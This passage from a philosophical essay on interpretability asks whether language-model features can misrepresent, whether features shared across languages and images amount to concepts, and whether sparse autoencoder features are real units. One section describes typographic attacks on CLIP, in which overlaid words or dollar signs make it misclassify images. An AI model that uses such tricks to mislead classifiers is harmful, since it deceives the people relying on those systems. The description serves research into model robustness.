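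The difficulty is the requirement that the probability be one. In the invented sample, a passage has only a 0.6 probability of being about the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature is active. If the feature behaved this way during training, it only ever indicated the long disjunction. Some theorists require only that the state raise the probability of what it represents. But an active bridge feature also raises the probability that the passage mentions fog or tourists, so these theorists need another way to determine what the feature represents.

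Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan explain a thing's function by what it was selected for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function, so it is malfunctioning. Likewise, an internal state can have the function of responding to something, and it misrepresents when it occurs and that thing is absent.

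But selection may not settle what a state represents. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured it because it helped toads catch flies. According to Neander, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the state represents small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a rolling pellet has represented it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Millikan puts more weight on how the rest of the animal uses the state. Snapping succeeds only if the object is food, so on her view the state represents food, and the toad has misrepresented the pellet.

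The two approaches can also disagree about the bridge feature. Suppose training shaped it to respond to suspension bridges in San Francisco, and it is active on a passage about the Bay Bridge. On Neander's approach, the activation is not an error. On Millikan's, that depends on how later layers use it. If they use it to make "Golden Gate" a more likely continuation, that use succeeds only when the passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the activation is an error.

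Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, doesn't rely on history. Both zebras and mules painted to look like zebras cause thoughts of zebras. But painted mules cause the thought only because zebras do, while zebras would still cause it if painted mules didn't. The thought is therefore about zebras, and applying it to a painted mule is a mistake.

In principle, researchers could use further training to test whether some of a feature's activations are errors. Suppose some training could stop the feature responding to the Bay Bridge without changing its response to the Golden Gate Bridge, but any training that removed the Golden Gate response also removed the Bay Bridge response. The Bay Bridge activations would then depend on the Golden Gate ones and would count as errors. The result would presumably differ for the feature for the letters "coff". It responds to coffee only through those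 letters, so if it stopped responding to them, it would also stop responding to coffee. Its content would be the letters, and its activity on "coffin" would be correct.

The same reasoning is a problem for the bridge feature, because it too responds to the bridge only through text. A defender of Fodor could reasonably reply that many different descriptions activate the feature and that none is indispensable, but this reply depends on how varied the descriptions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach has won general agreement, and attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes tend to presuppose the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain.

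### Training as a source of functions

Evolution did not select anyone's ancestors for thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, so theories based on selection need another source of functions for most human concepts. Many defenders of these theories accept learning as one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training is the same kind of source of functions for language models.

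Coelho Mollo and Millière start from two requirements on representation. The system must use a state because of the information it carries, and the state must have the function of carrying that information, since otherwise it could not misrepresent. Language models meet the first requirement indirectly, by learning from text written by people who have dealt with the world, much as most of us learned about enriched uranium from others. The second requirement is harder to meet because the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the proximate function and argue that training can also establish ultimate functions, which concern the world.

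The clearer case comes after the initial training on text, when developers adjust a model to human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of responses and always choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm that makes the preferred responses more probable. On their account, this training selects internal states because they track the facts that make responses true. A state that leads the model to a false answer has therefore failed at its function, so a model that sometimes makes things up can still represent the world.

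Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious argument for the initial training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation is often more efficient than memorising the descriptions. In Othello-GPT, training favoured directions that encode whether a square is "mine", "yours" or "empty", because these helped the model predict legal moves. What such a direction encodes is correct if it matches the position on the board. They admit that Othello is unusual in having fixed pieces and exact rules, and expect something similar in general language models only in limited domains.

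If an engineer gave a model random weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly, both models would produce the same activations on every input. On their account, however, only the trained model could make a mistake, because nothing selected the other's states for any purpose. They allow that even brief further training would begin to give those states functions. If they are right, examining a network is not enough to tell whether one of its activations is an error, because that also depends on how the network was trained.

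Training may not be selection in the relevant sense. Natural selection works on a population of variants, while the usual training algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think the difference doesn't matter, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of failing to reach it. Some philosophers of biology also say selection occurs when a single brain keeps some connections over others, and on that view gradient descent could also count.

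*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that theories of this kind can explain what the states of an already organised system represent but not how representation first arises. The idea of a selected state that something else uses already assumes a system organised to use content. This may be a serious problem for explaining how a network with random weights comes to represent anything, but it matters less for whether a feature of a trained network can be wrong.

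### Bridges or text about bridges?

Suppose a novel describes a film-set replica of the Golden Gate Bridge and keeps calling it by the bridge's name. A language model will probably predict the novel's next words better if its Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, so training it to predict text would not discourage the activation, even though the real bridge is not in the story. The activation is arguably an error if the feature's function is to track the bridge, but correct if its function is to track the sort of thing people write about the bridge.

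Fodor made the same complaint about biology. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts it, if all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then selection for catching one is selection for catching the other, and the history of selection doesn't determine which of them the state represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as a leading reason for doubting that anyone can explain content in natural terms. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the disjunction problem from the problem of how far along the causal chain the content lies, and point out that a theory has to solve both together. The bridge feature raises both problems, since we have to decide whether it represents one bridge or several, and whether it represents bridges or words.

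We can't infer that the feature's content is text just because the training objective was. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy, because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Avoiding the fallacy leaves open the possibility that the feature is about the world, but doesn't show that it is.

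Training on preferences is better evidence, but it is less decisive than the imagined case suggests, because real judges reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a false belief about when the bridge opened, training will favour the state that produces the false date. The training history is then consistent with saying either that the state's function is to track the truth, which the judges failed to enforce, or that its function is to track what judges accept.

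Coelho Mollo and Millière think general worries about determinate content are misguided, because theories of content should be judged by how well they explain a system's behaviour. That may be sensible for their purposes, since they only want to show that a model's states have some meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters. It is less satisfactory here, because whether the feature's activity on the Bay Bridge is a misapplication depends on exactly what the feature represents. If that is indeterminate, it is also indeterminate whether the activity is an error.

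### What did training select?

Even if training creates functions, features may not have them. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute the function to a configuration of weights, and the training algorithm did not select among features.

A little algebra shows what training does to a direction. Suppose a layer computes its activation as x = Wz, where z is the list of numbers coming in and W is the table of weights. Let g be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of x rises. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes W by −ηgzᵀ. On the same input, the projection of the activation on a direction d of length one then changes by

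−η(g · d)‖z‖²

The step therefore moves the activation further along d when that lowers the loss, and back when that raises it. If g = (−2, 1) and η‖z‖² = 0.1, the projection on (1, 0) rises by 0.2, the one on (0, 1) falls by 0.1, and the one on (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.04.

So training does act on the bridge direction, and its effect depends on whether that direction helps. But the formula holds for every direction in the space, including many that no one would label, and it gives no special status to dictionary entries, some of which may be artefacts.

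This doesn't necessarily prevent a direction from having a function. Natural selection acts on whole animals, yet hearts have functions because of what they contribute. A direction could have a function in the same way if its contribution on passages about the bridge explains why training kept the weights that produce it. To show this, researchers would need to compare versions of the model saved during training and check whether removing the direction makes predictions about the bridge worse as the direction takes shape. Landau and Keren similarly ask researchers to identify which parts of a model carry content and how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task.

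An apparent misrepresentation may also be an error in the researcher's dictionary rather than in the model. Because features interfere with one another, a dictionary entry can have a small positive strength on a passage unrelated to its label. If thresholds in later layers remove that small value, the model never treats the passage as being about what the label names, so it has not misrepresented the passage.

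### Correction by others, and knowing that one is wrong

On another view, this history is unnecessary. Beckmann and Queloz require only that the difference between correct and incorrect application depend on something sufficiently independent of what seems correct to the individual applying the concept. They cite the philosopher Ulf Hlobil for the view that it is enough if third parties can assess the applications. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since people judge their answers both in training and in use. For example, people can tell that a chatbot is wrong when it calls itself the Golden Gate Bridge.

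But people mostly assess what a model writes, and rarely its activations. When researchers do assess a feature, they usually judge it against its label. By that standard, the "coff" feature was wrong about coffins while its label was "references to coffee", and would stop being wrong if someone corrected the label. Outside assessment is also a weak condition. The owner of the tomato-sorting machine can complain about its mistakes, but the machine doesn't thereby acquire the concept of red. Defenders of the view could require more, for example that the user respond to correction, but that would be a condition beyond outside assessment.

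The philosopher Donald Davidson set a much higher standard. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and stands barking up it, though the cat has swerved and climbed a nearby maple. Davidson denied that the dog has any beliefs, even the false one we would naturally ascribe to it, that the cat is in the oak. He argued that to have beliefs one must have the concept of belief, and so must grasp that what one believes may be false. He used surprise to illustrate this. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I realise that what I believed was false, which is more than going from one state to another. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could do this.

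Many philosophers find the standard too high, because it also seems to deny beliefs to young children, who appear to get things wrong well before they can think about being wrong. But it does mark a real difference between a state that is in error and a thinker who recognises the error. Selection could at most give the bridge feature errors like a toad's. To recognise such an error, the model would need another state that represented the earlier identification as the model's own and as false. The code-error feature is active on faulty code, but that doesn't show that the model recognises a mistake as its own. Chatbots' apologies when users correct them don't show this either, because an apology is likely to follow a complaint whether or not the complaint is justified.

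## Do features shared across languages and images show abstract concepts?

Unlike the "coff" feature, which depends on one spelling, a feature that is active on "small" in English, *petit* in French and 小 in Chinese can't depend on any single spelling, because the three words have no letters in common. If it were also active on a picture of a mouse beside an elephant, it might seem to represent smallness itself, whether in words or images.

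Psychologists call a representation amodal if it does not depend on the sense or format through which the information came. A multimodal unit only has to respond to several formats, which it could do by having a separate trigger for each. Similarly, a unit that responds to several languages might have a separate trigger for each language.

The claim that a model has an abstract concept of smallness can mean any of three things. The weakest is that some unit responds to many forms of one thing. A stronger claim is that the model computes with a shared code, so that it gets from "small" to "large" by the same steps in French as in English. The first claim could be true without the second, since a unit could respond to "small" in twelve languages while the model used a separate circuit for each. The strongest claim is that the shared code is a concept. Even a model with a single circuit for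 all twelve languages might lack the concept, like Brandom's parrot, if the circuit only turned one word into another.

### The opposite of "small"

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which features influenced its answers. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language, and they activated features for largeness. Other features responded to the prompt's language and led the model to write the word for "large" in that language.

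Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on the English, French and Chinese prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features on all three. The circuit was therefore the same at the level of groups of related features, but the influential individual features varied a good deal from one language to another.

To test whether the model used a common code, the researchers swapped parts of the circuit. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. They also replaced the smallness features with hotness features, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. When they swapped the features that track language, the model answered the same question in a different language.

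If the model had a separate French circuit for French words, features from an English prompt would presumably not have affected it this way. The swaps are therefore better evidence of shared computation than the overlap in activity. The synonym swap needed six times the features' natural strength, which raises the same doubt as the extreme values used to steer the bridge feature. But it began to work at about four times the natural strength in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

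### How much do the languages share?

Because simple adjectives might be a special case, the researchers also took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one, a measure called intersection over union. If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 80 on its French translation and 60 on both, then 120 are active on at least one and the score is 0.5. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

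Features near the model's input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much more widely shared. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The gain was especially large for pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese, so common spellings are unlikely to explain it.

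But a feature can be active on both versions of a paragraph for reasons unrelated to meaning, for instance because it tracks position in the text. This worry became more pressing when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025 reported that the overlap rises with the length of the text, since longer texts might give stray activations more chances to coincide. To check, the researchers compared sentences from the beginning and end of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more than the last.

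One would expect this pattern if the model builds a more specific representation of the subject as it reads, because translations would share specific features that unrelated texts lack. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Independent researchers have found shared features in open models too. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each combination of language and grammatical property, such as tense, number or gender, they trained a linear probe and found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced the probe.

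These sets of features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. At that level, two languages would share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy on Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop.

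These removals show which features the probes use, but the model may use different ones. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the models translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine form into a feminine one, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. For some properties a single feature was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. They also had to tune the strength of the change separately for particular languages. This is weak evidence against a single shared code, although language-specific steps later in the model could explain it.

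Grammatical gender is also a reason not to read too much into the word "abstract". The word for the moon is feminine in French and masculine in German, though the moon itself is neither female nor male. A feature for feminine gender that works across languages represents a way of classifying words, and a model could use it to make adjectives agree without having any concept of femaleness. Grammatical number is different, because plural nouns usually refer to more than one thing.

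### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked whether a model can vary the concept and the language independently. They used activation patching, running a model on two prompts and copying an activation from one run into the other. In one example, the source prompt asks Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target run, one layer at a time.

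When the researchers copied at any layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it write "lemon" in Italian, a combination that was in neither prompt. Copying at about layer 17 or later made it write "book" in Italian. In this task, the model determines the output language several layers before the word's meaning reaches the last token, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

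This doesn't show that the model represents "book" the same way whatever the input language. It might have separate German-book and Dutch-book states and a separate way of translating each. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt.

Suppose each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part. If "book" contributes (4, 0), German contributes (0, 3) and Dutch contributes (0, −1), the activations for "book" are (4, 3) in German and (4, −1) in Dutch. Their average is (4, 1), which still contains the full 4 for "book". If concept and language were entangled, the average should be a mixture that fits no concept well, and the translation should get worse.

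The probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the variety of languages must have helped. The result held for several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. The researchers also inserted the averaged activation into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, and the model wrote definitions about as close to real ones as those it wrote when given the word itself.

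Separate circuits might still explain the improvement in translation. The average contains weak versions of the German and Dutch states for "book", and if each fed its own translation circuit, both circuits would raise the probability of the same Chinese word and their effects would add up. Dumas and colleagues compare the improvement to a majority vote. The definitions make this explanation less plausible, because the model would need another set of circuits for writing definitions from each language's states. A more direct test would be to subtract the part that the five activations have in common and see whether translation fails. If it still worked, the language-specific remainders would contain the meaning.

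The experiments used simple words for things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues say that more complex concepts might behave differently and that they didn't study words specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Is the shared code English?

A rival explanation is that the model translates everything into English before working on it. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues examined Llama-2's middle layers with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step to turn an activation into word probabilities. On simple tasks in other languages, the English word appeared in the middle layers, and the word in the right language appeared in later layers.

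The logit lens can only output words, however, so it gives the highest-scoring word even if the activation doesn't represent one. Suppose the final step scores the English word by the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the Chinese word by (0.6, 0.8), and the middle layer's activation is (1, 0). The English word scores 0.8 and the Chinese word 0.6, so the lens outputs the English word, though the activation is some distance from both directions. Wendler's team took a similar view, that the model works in a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages.

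If the shared space were really just English, a model trained without English should not develop one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. To find features, they used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict what the model's layers compute instead of reconstructing an activation.

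They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. With five languages, a feature active only on German scores 0, one equally active on two languages scores about 0.43, and one equally active on all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. An existing Llama model with a billion parameters also showed it, but the four-layer models the team trained on children's stories did not.

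This is good evidence that a shared middle region doesn't depend on English. It is weaker evidence that the shared features represent meaning, because a feature for commas could be equally active in every language and so score 1. It also doesn't show that models trained mostly on English are neutral between languages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness promoted the English word more directly than its French or Chinese counterparts, so English was something like the default output.

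These results are compatible if large models have a shared code that leans towards English. Researchers could test how far it leans using distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. A model could translate these words into another language that also separates them. The shared code can't consist of English words if the model's middle layers keep the two colours apart, but it probably does if they lose the distinction.

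Even if the code consisted of English words, the model could still have concepts. Many people report thinking in words, and an English speaker who learns French may find that the English word comes to mind first. An English code would be a reason to doubt that the code is amodal, but it would not settle whether the code is conceptual.

### A neuron for Spider-Man

The classic evidence about images comes from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP similar to human neurons that neuroscientists had described in 2005. Those human neurons responded to one famous person, such as Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name. One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and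 images of the word "spider". A face-detecting neuron in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but barely to drawings of faces or to text.

Goh and colleagues classified 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons as interpretable. They studied the neuron for Donald Trump most closely, labelling about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly (over 30 standard deviations above zero) were related to him. It responded less strongly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A neuron for Barack Obama also responded to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning responded to pictures of breakfast.

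These are associations, and a concept requires more selectivity. Someone who has the concept of Spider-Man associates him with spiders but doesn't mistake a spider for him. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists had used for the human neurons, because it might encourage people to overinterpret the artificial ones. They preferred to compare the artificial neurons to features that represent the topic of a text.

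The researchers' experiments with written labels show that CLIP does not reliably distinguish an object from writing associated with it. When they overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% probability and as a meerkat with 0.2%. They called this a typographic attack. OpenAI's summary of the research describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers used dollar signs to activate this neuron and make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten notes often had a similar effect in ordinary photographs.

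The attacks work because the neurons respond alike to a thing and to its name. People also apply a concept across formats, but they keep track of the format and know that a label reading "iPod" is not an iPod. However, CLIP learned to predict captions, and someone who posts a picture covered in the word "iPod" may well mention iPods in the caption. The neuron may therefore be correct in signaling that the picture has something to do with iPods, and the error may lie in treating that signal as a classification of the animal. Even so, a unit that doesn't distinguish a word from what it names is poor evidence for a concept of the thing.

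### Pictures in a text dictionary, and eyes made of punctuation

CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so it is less surprising that its units respond to both. The results from Claude 3 Sonnet were more unexpected because Templeton's team trained their dictionaries only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was still active on photographs of the bridge, and a feature for hidden backdoors in computer code responded to pictures of devices with concealed cameras. These pictures look nothing like code, but in both cases someone has hidden a means of access or spying.

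The dictionary learned only from text, but Claude itself had also learned from images, so captions may have linked the two. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) comes closer to removing that link. It studies a language model trained only on text, which the researchers connected to an image system through a single linear layer. They trained that layer on captions and left the language model unchanged. Some of the model's neurons still responded to particular contents of images, and changing those neurons could remove the corresponding things from the model's captions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits of visual features that support associations between images and text, which the researchers checked using steering.

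Text can also contain pictures, such as faces drawn in ASCII art, which uses ordinary keyboard characters, or in SVG, a code that describes a picture as a list of shapes. Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar studied both kinds of drawing in Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, after removing all comments that might have identified the drawings. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the small circles used as eyes in the SVG code.

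The feature's response to @ signs and circles depended on what came before them. An @ alone did not activate it, but an @ after the top two lines of a head did. A circle in the SVG code activated it only after another circle had established the face, and the activity disappeared when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face.

This bears on a second rival explanation, that a feature which seems abstract only responds to a long list of surface forms, such as "eye", *œil* or 眼睛. Any feature's triggers can be listed after the fact, so no finite set of tests can refute this outright. But the list for the eye feature would have to include whole drawings, since the same symbol counts as an eye in one place and not in another. The explanation works only if the list comes from what the model saw in training. Researchers could therefore invent a drawing code, explain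 it in the prompt and test whether the eye feature responds specifically to the eyes in a face drawn with it, since a stored list would have no entry for them.

Similar features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced model, sometimes seemed to be active on the wrong shapes. In an SVG drawing of a dog, a feature for eyes was also active on the ears and nose. After the researchers moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes in the code, a feature for mouths was most active on the dog's red collar. In another dog, drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code. Reordering the shapes in such code often leaves the picture unchanged, so these features depend on the order of the code as well as on what it depicts. What a person recognizes when reading the code line by line presumably depends on the order too.

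When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face in the style of a smiling example and steered it by lowering a "say smile" feature, it drew a frown, and at intermediate strengths it drew a straight mouth. Raising a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features that promote a word steered the drawings better than features that respond to what the word refers to, so recognising a smile and drawing one may depend on partly different features. If so, a single feature active on every kind of smile would be only part of what the model uses to recognise and draw smiles.

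### Do translations and captions explain the sharing?

A third rival explanation is that features are shared because people have already done the matching. The web contains translated pages, bilingual dictionaries and captioned photographs, and probably also drawings in code with comments such as "left eye". A model that learns from these could link the forms without grasping what they have in common. The model trained without English doesn't rule this out, because French, German, Arabic and Chinese web pages also include translations of one another. In the experiment with the unchanged language model, captions can't have created the neurons, but they did train the layer that connected images to those neurons.

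A direct test would be to train a model on several languages after removing translated and mixed-language documents as thoroughly as possible. If shared features still appeared, the model would have learned the correspondence from how each language is used, for example from the similar roles that the words for "small" and "large" play in all of them. For images, researchers could withhold every captioned picture of one kind of thing, such as lemons, while keeping text about lemons and captioned pictures of everything else.

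But a concept learned from translations isn't obviously worse. Children learn which things are called eyes partly because adults point and name them, and a student of French learns *petit* from a word list. How a model learned the link between two forms matters mainly if all it can do with them is replace one with the other. The antonym and definition experiments suggest that models can do more, because the same shared features, or the same averaged activation, are used in more than one task.

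A detector doesn't become a concept just by responding to the same thing in more formats. A trainer could teach Brandom's parrot to squawk when it sees red things, when it hears *rojo* and when it sees the written word "red". The parrot would then have a multimodal detector for red but still lack the concept.

The parrot could not learn something through one format and use it in another. Anthropic suggests that Claude might learn something in one language and apply it in another, and other models already show a form of this. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a finding that training a model to avoid toxic text in one language also reduces toxicity in others. But avoiding toxic text is a general tendency, and a model can have it without the concept of toxicity, just as the toddler can be cranky without the concept of crankiness. A better test would be to teach a model a new fact about lemons in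 French and see whether it draws conclusions that depend on that fact in Chinese.

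## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders real units of the model?

Templeton's team trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on Claude. If they had trained only the smallest, the best-known feature in the field might have been one for famous landmarks instead of the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude would still have been the same model, with whatever concepts it already had. If the features found depend on which autoencoder the researcher chooses, then saying that a model has a certain concept may describe the autoencoder rather than the model.

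Some dependence on the choice of sparse autoencoder is harmless. A large-scale map shows real streets that a small-scale map leaves out. It would be more worrying if two maps of the same town at the same scale showed different streets.

### How one feature becomes several

A layer might represent a woman's name as the sum of two directions, one shared by all women's names and one specific to that name. A small dictionary would probably have a single entry for women's names, because that entry helps on many tokens, but its reconstructions would lose the difference between Lily and Mary. A larger dictionary can reduce the error by including entries for individual names. If every common name gets an entry, each of those entries can include the shared direction, which makes the general entry redundant. Researchers call this feature splitting. The reconstruction still contains the information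 that Lily is a woman's name, but no entry represents women's names in general.

Splitting need not be a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with separate entries for tokens that begin with a capital L and tokens that begin with a lower-case l. Both are easy to recognise, and a researcher can treat them as one if that is more useful.

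The same team identified a worse variant, feature absorption, in which the general entry remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. A small calculation shows why training favours this.

In a toy layer of two neurons, women's names add (1, 0) to the activation, and the name Lily adds a further (0, 1). "Mary", which has no direction of its own, gives the activation (1, 0), and "Lily" gives (1, 1). The dictionary has one entry for women's names and one for Lily, and the sparsity penalty has weight λ = 0.1.

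Without absorption, the entries' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). On "Lily" both are active at strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact:

penalty = 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.20

With absorption, the Lily entry has the direction (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41. The encoder's list for the women's-names entry becomes (1, −1), so on "Mary" its strength is 1 − 0 = 1, and on "Lily" it is 1 − 1 = 0. Only the Lily entry is active on "Lily", and the reconstruction is again exact:

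penalty = 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.14

The penalty on "Mary" is 0.10 with or without absorption. For 100 women's names, 20 of them "Lily", the total penalty is 12.0 without absorption and 10.8 with it. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss is lower if the women's-names entry does not activate on "Lily".

Chanin and colleagues prove in general that absorption lowers the average total strength of the two entries. If p is the proportion of tokens on which both features are present, q the proportion with only the general one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, that average is p(2 − δ) + q. The formula ignores the lengths of the directions, so it overstates the reduction in a loss that counts them, but even with lengths included the penalty falls all the way to complete absorption.

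In simulations with four known features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. This is a problem for anyone using autoencoders to look for concepts, because many concepts are related in the same way, as sparrows are to birds.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model that had been trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 entries had one that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry was not active on "Lily", because a separate entry covered that name.

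### The missing S in "short"

To measure absorption, researchers need a property whose presence is never in doubt, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma's activations and compared each probe with the dictionary entry that best matched it.

One sparse autoencoder feature seemed to stand for words that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of its activations that were correct with the proportion of S words it activated on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although a probe classified the word correctly and Gemma could spell it. A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

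The direction of the "short" entry had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (the measure is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular), about a fifth of the general S entry's similarity. But on "short" it was active at about five times the general entry's usual strength, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction. When the researchers switched it off, Gemma's preference for the correct letter dropped far more than when they switched off any other entry. The large effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" entry and repeated the experiment, so the information that "short" begins with S had reached the output through an entry that would naturally be labelled "short".

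Chanin's team found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only cases in which the general entry does not activate at all and a single other entry dominates, so it probably underestimates the problem. All the cases concern spelling, though, and it would be useful to have the same measurements for something closer to meaning.

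Absorption is one reason a highly specific feature can have low sensitivity. The dictionary is responsible for the missed cases, since Gemma itself handled "short" correctly. So if the bridge feature did not activate on a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, we couldn't conclude that the model had failed to recognise the bridge.

### Stitching dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a large enough dictionary would give a definitive list of features. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). It tests completeness and atomicity, mostly with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

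To test whether a dictionary is complete, researchers used a method called stitching. They copied a single entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now counts it twice. For example, if the activation is (1, 0) and the dictionary already reconstructs it exactly, a second entry for the same thing changes the reconstruction to (2, 0), an error of 1. In that case the researchers replaced the overlapping entries in the smaller dictionary with the larger one's versions.

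Adding new entries and swapping overlapping ones took the dictionary in steps from 768 entries to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. In the step from 768 to 1,536, 657 entries in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, which so far fits the comparison with maps.

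But some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries of the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations, like the entry for French legal text that the sparsity penalty favoured in an earlier example. To check, Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 directions of one dictionary as activations and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them, with 2,304 entries. On average, four of these were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's components, another language model picked that feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

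The decomposition is informative but far from exact, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The pieces also may not be more real than the whole. A sparsity penalty produced them too, and few people's concept of Einstein includes a capital E. The researchers conclude that no size of dictionary yields a canonical set of units, and they don't claim that the smaller pieces are the true ones. They advise choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionary as large as those for Claude, so some other method might still find canonical units.

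### The same data and a different seed

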